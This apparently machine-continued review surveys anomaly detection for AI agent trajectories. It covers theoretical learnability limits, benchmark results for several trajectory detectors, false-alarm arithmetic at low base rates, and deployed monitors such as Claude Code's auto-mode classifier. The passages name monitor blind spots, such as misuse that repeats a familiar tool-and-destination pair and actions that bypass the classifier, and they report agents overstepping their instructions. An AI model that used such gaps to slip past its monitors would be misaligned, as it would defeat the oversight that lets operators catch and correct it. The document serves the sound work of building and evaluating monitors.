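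The results so far concern a recent log that contains anomalies. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked what is possible when a detector learns only from normal records and must handle many different abnormal distributions. They published an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, in 2024. Out-of-distribution detection usually also involves sorting the normal records into classes, but with a single normal class it is the problem discussed here.

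The problem counts as learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that any detector in a given set can achieve. The same rate of convergence must hold for every combination of P0, P1 and π under consideration. If all combinations are possible, the problem is not learnable for any set containing at least two detectors that classify differently (Theorem 4).

The reason is that a normal log contains no information about π. The algorithm must therefore produce a detector that is nearly optimal for every π, which requires minimising false alarms and misses simultaneously. Suppose that normal records follow a standard Gaussian and abnormal ones follow the same Gaussian shifted to mean 3. The threshold with the fewest total errors is 1.5 if half the records are abnormal and about 4.6 if one in 10,000 is. No single threshold is best for both, and the same conflict arises whenever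 the two distributions overlap and the set of candidate detectors includes some that flag almost nothing and others that flag almost everything.

Measuring performance by AUC removes π from the problem, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for AUC (Theorem 6). If anomalies might lie around either 3 or −3, the best ranking puts high values first in the first case and low values first in the second, and there is no way to tell from the normal log which case applies.

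These theorems compare the algorithm with a detector designed by someone who knows P1, so a detector can still be useful when the problem is "not learnable". In the earlier example with abnormal values around 3, the level-set detector caught 85% of them and the best detector 91%. But the level-set detector can also miss every anomaly, as it did when they all lay in a tiny interval around zero.

Fang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the problem is not learnable for sets of detectors with a finite VC dimension, even if normal and abnormal behaviour never overlap (Theorem 5). In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) remove the restriction on the set of detectors. They also relax the definition of learnability, so that the number of records may depend on the distributions and the algorithm may decide when to stop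 collecting. Detection is still impossible in general, because infinitely many pairs of distributions are consistent with any finite log.

For example, suppose 1,000 normal records are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If normal behaviour fills the whole interval, a good detector should accept all of it. But the records may come from a trillion separate points in the interval, with abnormal behaviour filling the gaps. The records look the same in both cases, so a detector that is right in the first case misses nearly every anomaly in the second.

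Garov and Chaudhuri identify further conditions that exclude such cases:

| Assumption | Learnable if the number of records may depend on the distributions | Learnable with a number of records fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ between normal and abnormal behaviour | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited diameter |
| No overlap, and P0 or P1 has a density that changes at a limited rate | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited diameter |
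| No overlap, and a convex normal region | No, with two or more features | No |
| No overlap, and a convex normal region on which P0 has a density | Yes | No |

Their basic method accepts a record only if it is normal in every situation that fits both the log and the assumptions. With a gap of τ, this means accepting records within τ of a normal training record and flagging the rest, as in the old method of drawing a ball around each training record. If the gap is real, the detector catches every anomaly, including kinds that nobody has imagined. More data only reduces false alarms. If the normal region is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points, the method accepts everything between training records.

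The gap method again needs far more records as features are added. Suppose that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that τ is 0.1. With two features, the space can be divided into 225 cells so that any two records in the same cell are within τ of each other. About 830,000 vetted records are then enough to bring the expected false positive rate down to 0.0001, whatever the distribution of normal behaviour. With ten features, the same calculation gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ records, although far fewer may be enough if real records occupy only a small part of the space. The detection guarantee also requires that the vetted log contains no hidden anomalies.

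The assumption of a gap between normal and abnormal text is doubtful for agent logs, because the two supports usually overlap and a harmful query can differ from a routine one by a single word. Whether the two kinds of query are at least τ apart depends on the embedding. The operator can check this for known incidents, but not for unforeseen ones.

Fang and colleagues state the general requirement as a compatibility condition. For each possible normal distribution, a single detector must come close to both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest miss rate, against every abnormal distribution that could occur alongside that normal one. If only finitely many normal distributions are possible and the records lie in a bounded region, the problem is learnable exactly when this condition holds (Theorem 11). An operator can therefore make a guarantee possible by ruling out some abnormal distributions,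 but must justify ruling them out with knowledge from outside the log.

Detection is also easier when the records can take only finitely many values. For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that this condition is necessary and sufficient for detection to be learnable when normal and abnormal behaviour don't overlap. The detector can learn which values are normal and flag the rest, which is practical if the operator reduces each action to a few categories. Suppose an agent's actions consist of 2,000 possible combinations of a tool and a destination. After about 7.4 million independent vetted actions, flagging every combination absent from the vetted log has an expected false positive rate of at most 0.0001. The detector is certain to catch any unforeseen misuse with a new combination, such as the first message to an unknown server. It can't catch misuse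 that repeats a logged combination, such as requesting salaries through the same tool and from the same database that the agent uses for stock levels.

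## How well does anomaly detection work on agent trajectories?

In tests where anomalies are common, the best detectors built for trajectories catch about 80% to 96% of abnormal trajectories and flag between 1% and 17% of normal ones. If one trajectory in 10,000 were abnormal, fewer than 1% of these detectors' alarms would be correct. A higher threshold might raise that share for some of them, but none of the tests had enough normal trajectories to show it.

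### Length, task and order

Trajectories vary in length, but an isolation forest or a one-class support vector machine needs a fixed number of features. Averaging the step embeddings solves this but dilutes individual bad steps. Averages also vary less than single steps, which only partly offsets the dilution. Suppose steps are independent and normal steps have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction of the embedding. The average of n steps then has a standard deviation of 1/√n, and one step 6 units from the normal mean shifts the average by 6/n, or 6/√n of its standard deviations. That is 3 standard deviations for a trajectory of four steps but only 0.85 for one of 50. Differences between tasks make the averages vary more, which hides the bad step further.

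Averaging also discards order. An agent that checks a customer's identity and then sends a refund has the same average as one that sends the refund first. Scoring each step separately and keeping the highest score prevents normal steps from diluting an unusual one, but it also ignores order, and longer trajectories are more likely to raise a false alarm because they have more steps. The detector also needs the task as input, because a coherent sequence of actions can belong to a different task.

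### A model of tasks and sequences

Advani tested several ways of handling these problems. The training data was 5,752 correct trajectories from two public collections, one of plain-language commands in fields such as banking and telecoms, the other of structured tool calls. The main test used 1,000 other correct trajectories and 836 that GPT-5 had altered by inserting one to three wrong steps. For example, one altered plan for changing a telecoms contract included a search for new applications to download.

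The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high. It also depends on the abnormal share, and on a test set that is half abnormal, a detector that flags everything gets 0.67. These are the results on the main test, with the false positive rates that the numbers of trajectories imply:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false positive rate |
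|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest on averages | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 78% |
| One-class support vector machine on averages | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 73% |
| Variational autoencoder on averages | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 8% |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 5% |

The first two methods flagged correct trajectories slightly more often than altered ones, so they were no better than guessing. Averaging, which Advani blames, can't be the whole explanation, because the variational autoencoder, which encodes each record as a probability distribution instead of a point, also used averages and did much better.

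Advani next fine-tuned an embedding model so that each task lay close to its own correct trajectory. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the method ignored the order of steps and transferred badly between the two formats.

The final version, Trajectory Guard, turns the task into a vector t of 128 numbers. A recurrent network, which updates its internal state after each step, reads the trajectory in order and produces a second vector s of the same size. Another recurrent network tries to rebuild the steps from s. Training minimises

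max(0, dist(t, s) − dist(t, s′) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error

where s′ is the vector of a trajectory from a different task. The first term teaches the model which plans suit which tasks, and the second teaches it how correct plans are usually put together. On validation data, F1 was 0.82 with the first term alone, 0.75 with the second alone and 0.92 with both. On the main test it was 0.88 for the plain-language commands and 0.94 for the tool calls.

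F1 fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten. Advani attributes this to compressing every trajectory into 128 numbers. This drop is a serious limitation for coding agents, which can take hundreds of steps.

Trajectory Guard trains only on correct trajectories and creates artificial anomalies by pairing them with the wrong tasks. But Advani set its threshold using trajectories that GPT-5 had altered in the same way as those in the test, which gave it an advantage. The inserted steps also make a trajectory longer, so it may have detected some altered trajectories by their length alone.

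On two outside collections of real failures, Trajectory Guard caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous trajectories from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 multi-agent system failures from Who&When. Neither test included normal trajectories, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Trajectory Guard may also have been reacting partly to unfamiliar formats.

### Profiles of normal tool order

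*TraceAegis* uses explicit rules instead of a single vector. It works out from logs of normal runs which tools come before others and which can appear in either order. It then splits each run into short units. If a clinic's agent refers a patient to orthopaedics and psychiatry, the two referrals become separate units, so their order doesn't matter. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopaedics. The detector flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit or a familiar unit under the wrong conditions, such as foot pain before a referral to an ear, nose and throat department.

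The method needs no abnormal examples. The data came from two simulated agents, one for clinic referrals and one for company purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs each. The reported figures imply that the test used about 300 normal runs per agent. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the method's F1 was 0.97 for the clinic and 0.93 for purchasing, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 when the same model judged the runs directly. Without the division into units, the clinic F1 fell to 0.76.

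In a technology company's security exercise, the method also caught 132 of 140 runs (94%) in which testers had disturbed the normal sequence, but we can infer little about its precision without a false positive rate.

All these agents follow fixed workflows, and normal runs of the simulated agents average only five to nine tool calls. A general coding agent constantly combines its tools in new ways, and each new combination would raise an alarm. The method therefore suits agents with narrow jobs much better than those with broad ones.

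### Learning from abnormal trajectories

*TrajAD* creates the abnormal examples it needs for training. Its pipeline takes correct trajectories from five fields, including mathematics, coding and web navigation, changes one step in each, and has a language model continue from there. The changes produce failed tasks, wasted steps, and agents that carry on when they should stop. The resulting dataset has 63,484 trajectories, half of them abnormal, with the position of each error known. *TrajAD* then trains Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to classify a trajectory and identify its first faulty step.

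On held-out trajectories, the trained model had a precision of 83%, a recall of 82% and a mean F1 of 0.82 across the normal and abnormal classes. The same model without this training had an F1 of 0.70, and a version twice as large had 0.68. The trained model identified both the position and the content of the error in 54% of cases, compared with less than 10% for every untrained model.

The detector also worked on a kind of task it had not trained on. When the training data left out tasks in simulated physical environments, F1 on those tasks was 0.83, almost the same as when they were included, though its success at locating errors fell from 53% to 38%. This is evidence that detection transfers between kinds of work, but the test didn't cover new kinds of anomaly, because it used the same three kinds as the training data.

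Because real mistakes may differ from manufactured ones, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, collected errors that arose naturally when OpenClaw, an agent program, ran tool-use tasks with six different models. A language model checked 31,264 trajectories for faults such as ignoring an error message or writing to a file before resolving an ambiguity. Of the 31,135 runs that completed their task, 9.3% contained such a fault. An operator who treats every successful run as normal may therefore be training a detector on many faulty runs.

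They then trained Gemma 3 12B, a medium-sized model, on these labels and tested it on 2,646 trajectories, of which 14.8% were abnormal. Its recall was 81% and its precision was 66%. GPT-5.4, without special training, had the same recall but only 29% precision. The trained model kept its advantage when its training data left out all trajectories from one of the six agent models. Its F1 on that model's trajectories was 0.77, compared with 0.79 when the training data included them.

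The labels limit what such a test can show. Two people independently checked 300 of the test trajectories and disagreed on whether 22 were abnormal, although only 25 were abnormal in the final count. If reviewers disagree about 7% of trajectories, nobody can measure a false positive rate of 0.01% without a much more precise definition of a fault.

### Finding the faulty step after a failure

A narrower use of one-class learning is to find out where a failed run went wrong. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a detector called OAT on about 80 successful trajectories and no failures. It represents each step by the activations of a language model, averaged within the step and reduced to 64 numbers. It then draws a smooth curve X through the steps and learns how a hidden state z should change as the curve moves:

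dz = f(z) dX

Here f is a small neural network. The hidden state gives a predicted vector for each step, and the anomaly score is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors. A step that departs from the usual sequence of steps in successful runs should therefore score highly.

The main test used 88 failed runs in which people had marked the steps that contributed to the failure:

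| Method | F1 for faulty steps | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One step chosen at random | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| OAT, three highest-scoring steps | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| OAT, conformal threshold | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Yeh and colleagues emphasise OAT's large improvement over GPT-5, which did worse than choosing a step at random. Its improvement over the two classical detectors is much smaller. These detectors scored each step separately, unlike the ones in Advani's test that used averages, so step-level scoring may explain more of OAT's success than the equation does.

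OAT's AUC was higher on the Who&When failures, which came from a different model and from groups of agents. It scored 0.76 there, and GPT-5 scored 0.58. OAT needed an adjustment that used unlabelled Who&When trajectories to make their activations statistically similar to those in its training data.

OAT was tested only on failed runs, so these results don't show that it could find failures in an unsorted log. Its conformal threshold allows false alarms on 20% of normal steps. If these false alarms were independent, 89% of normal ten-step trajectories would contain at least one.

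### Groups of agents

When several agents share a task, an anomaly may lie in the messages between them. Graph detectors represent each agent as a point and each exchange of messages as a link. According to *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), detectors that need no labels try to rebuild the graph and use the error as a score, train on artificial abnormal examples, or measure how closely each point resembles its neighbours. The last method works poorly if the neighbours misbehave together, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

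Other graph detectors do need labels. G-Safeguard, which *SAIGuard* (2026) uses as a baseline, learns from labelled examples to recognise harmful agents and then isolates them.

The broadest comparison covers 25 detectors. Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, had groups of agents solve puzzles modelled on escape rooms. Each subtask has a known answer, so a program can label every step without human or model judgement. The evaluation used 17,180 steps by agents built on five models, and 19.7% of the steps were wrong. The best AUC depended heavily on the labels available for training:

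| Information for the detector | Best detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Gemma 4, a language model, as judge | 0.60 |
| Normal steps only | DOMINANT, which rebuilds the graph | 0.70 |
| Some labelled anomalies (5%) | Deep SAD and G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
| Full labels | XGBoost, which combines decision trees | 0.88 |

If scores were Gaussian, even a detector with an AUC of 0.88 would catch only 2% of wrong steps at a false positive rate of 0.0001. However, the test puts detectors that use no labels at a disadvantage, because they look for rare behaviour and a fifth of the steps were wrong.

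Planning errors were the hardest to detect. When agents chose the wrong puzzle to solve next, the average AUC across detectors was 0.51, which is practically chance. The first error in a chain was also slightly harder to detect than the same kind of error elsewhere, while errors in the middle of a chain were easier. A detector may therefore flag the consequences of a mistake before the mistake itself, which is too late if the first step caused the damage.

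### What the scores mean when anomalies are rare

Precision p and recall r from a test set with abnormal share π_t are enough to recover the false positive rate:

α = r × π_t / (1 − π_t) × (1 − p) / p

If a balanced test gives a precision and a recall of 0.90, α is 0.10. On the running example of a million trajectories a day, 100 of them abnormal, this detector would raise 90 correct alarms and 99,990 false ones. Only 0.09% of its 100,080 alarms would be correct. The same conversion gives these figures for the published trajectory detectors:

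| Detector and test | Training data | Detection rate | False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | Normal; altered trajectories set the threshold | 91% | 4.9% | 49,000 | 0.19% |
| *TraceAegis* with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | Normal | 96% | 3.3% | 33,000 | 0.29% |
| *TraceAegis* with Gemini 2.0 Flash, purchasing | Normal | 86% | 1.0% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
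| *TrajAD* | Normal and altered | 82% | about 17% | 170,000 | 0.05% |
| Trained Gemma 3 12B, *OpenClawBench* | Normal and labelled natural anomalies | 81% | 7.3% | 73,000 | 0.11% |
| GPT-5.4, *OpenClawBench* | No special training | 81% | 35% | 347,000 | 0.02% |

The rows can't be used to rank the detectors, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as abnormal. The *TrajAD* figure is approximate, since its precision and recall may be averages over both classes. The lowest false positive rate, 1.0%, comes from about three false alarms in 300 normal runs, so the true rate could easily be a third of that or triple it.

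These figures also describe a single threshold. Advani chose Trajectory Guard's threshold to maximise F1 on a roughly balanced set, which makes it unsuitable for rare anomalies. If Trajectory Guard's scores were Gaussian, raising the threshold until the false positive rate was 0.0001 would lower the detection rate to about 23%, giving 23 correct alarms and 100 false ones a day. This precision of 19% would be usable, but the estimate extrapolates far beyond the 1,000 normal trajectories in the test.

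*TrajAD*, the detectors in *OpenClawBench* and language models asked for a verdict answer only "normal" or "abnormal", so they have no threshold to raise. An operator could ask for a numerical rating instead, but would need new tests of how well the rating separates rare anomalies from normal work.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a trajectory, given its task, without any training on normal logs. On Advani's main test, Gemini Flash 1.5 had an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for Trajectory Guard. Gemini caught 98% of the altered trajectories, with an implied false positive rate of about 6%. GPT-4o Mini also reached 0.92, while a DeepSeek model reached 0.85 because it flagged about 23% of the correct trajectories. Newer models might do better.

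The specialised detectors are faster. Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds per trajectory on a modest graphics processor, while the three judges took between 557 and 735 milliseconds. At those rates, Trajectory Guard would need about nine hours to check a million trajectories on one processor. A judge would need at least 155 hours, but seven parallel streams could finish within a day. The difference therefore matters more for stopping an action before it happens than for reviewing the previous day's log.

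Judges that reason at length are much slower. In tests by Yeh and colleagues, GPT-5 took about 40 seconds and 3,000 output tokens per failed run. At that rate, judging a million trajectories a day would require about 460 parallel streams and three billion output tokens. OAT took seven milliseconds if the agent's activations were already saved, and about one second if they had to be recomputed. In *MAADBench*, language-model judges cost roughly 100 times as much as conventional detectors.

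Judges and specialised detectors also make different mistakes. In the clinic test, DeepSeek-V3 missed 37 of the 150 abnormal runs whose tool order was familiar but didn't fit the patient, while *TraceAegis* with the same model missed two. In an example from *TrajAD*, an untrained model didn't notice that an agent kept cleaning the same object, because the task still ended correctly. A profile of past tool use, however, can flag a sensible new way of working that a judge would recognise as harmless.

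How much a judge flags depends greatly on its instructions. According to *TrajAD*, untrained models tend to assume that an agent's actions are valid and so miss subtle anomalies. In *OpenClawBench*, untrained models instead flagged 42% to 50% of all trajectories, although only 14.8% were abnormal. When Liu and colleagues added a guide to their definitions of faults, GPT-5.4's F1 on the human-labelled trajectories rose from 0.29 to 0.56, and MiniMax-M3's rose from 0.30 to 0.70. Much of the original error therefore came from a disagreement about what to look for. The test included only 25 abnormal trajectories, so the exact gains are uncertain. The guide also covers only five known kinds of fault and may not help judges detect others.

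### Monitoring in use

Developers' published accounts describe systems that look for specified kinds of misbehaviour, sometimes with a statistical detector as a first stage. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a three-layer service. Fast statistical models pick out unusual sessions, a slower reasoning step analyses those sessions, and a final layer examines individual tool calls. The service works on logs after the fact, so it doesn't delay the agent. The overview gives no error rates.

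Advani's figures allow a rough estimate of how well two detectors would work in sequence. Suppose Trajectory Guard screened a million trajectories and Gemini Flash 1.5 judged the roughly 49,000 it flagged. If their errors were independent, 89 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones would remain, a precision of 3%. Precision would be lower if the two models made the same mistakes. Judging only the flagged trajectories would take eight hours, instead of a week for all million.

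OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents has a far lower alert rate than any of the research detectors. It raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts on tens of millions of trajectories in five months. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would have raised at least half a million on the same trajectories. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company's safety oversight and security teams reviewed the alerts, and that faster monitoring could eventually allow checks before an agent acts. The number of abnormal trajectories that raised no alert is unknown.

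Anthropic has published false-positive and false-negative rates for auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage blocked 8.5% of acceptable actions and the full pipeline blocked 0.4%, according to the blog gu-log (2026). The full pipeline missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few examples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

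If one action in 10,000 were unacceptable, these rates would give a precision of about 2%. If the classifier checked 50 independent actions in a trajectory, it would wrongly block at least one action in 18% of normal trajectories. Auto mode can tolerate this because a false alarm seldom requires an investigation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user, and that manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It also says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. This is the developer's own assessment, and it compares auto mode with people clicking through prompts, not with a perfect reviewer.

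An outside stress test of auto mode was much less favourable. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the testers gave the agent 128 variations of four maintenance tasks, such as deleting old code branches and restarting services. Auto mode blocked 27 (19%) of the 142 actions it should have blocked and 20% of the acceptable ones, so it didn't distinguish between the two on this test. This summary is second-hand, and another Claude model did much of the labelling. The prompts also deliberately varied how specific and risky the requests were, so the rates don't describe everyday use.

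The test's figures imply that about 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, so a better classifier would not have caught them. The classifier's own error rates would not reveal this weakness. Anthropic explains that most actions are allowed before they reach the classifier, either because they use tools from a fixed list of those that can't change anything or because the user's settings permit them.
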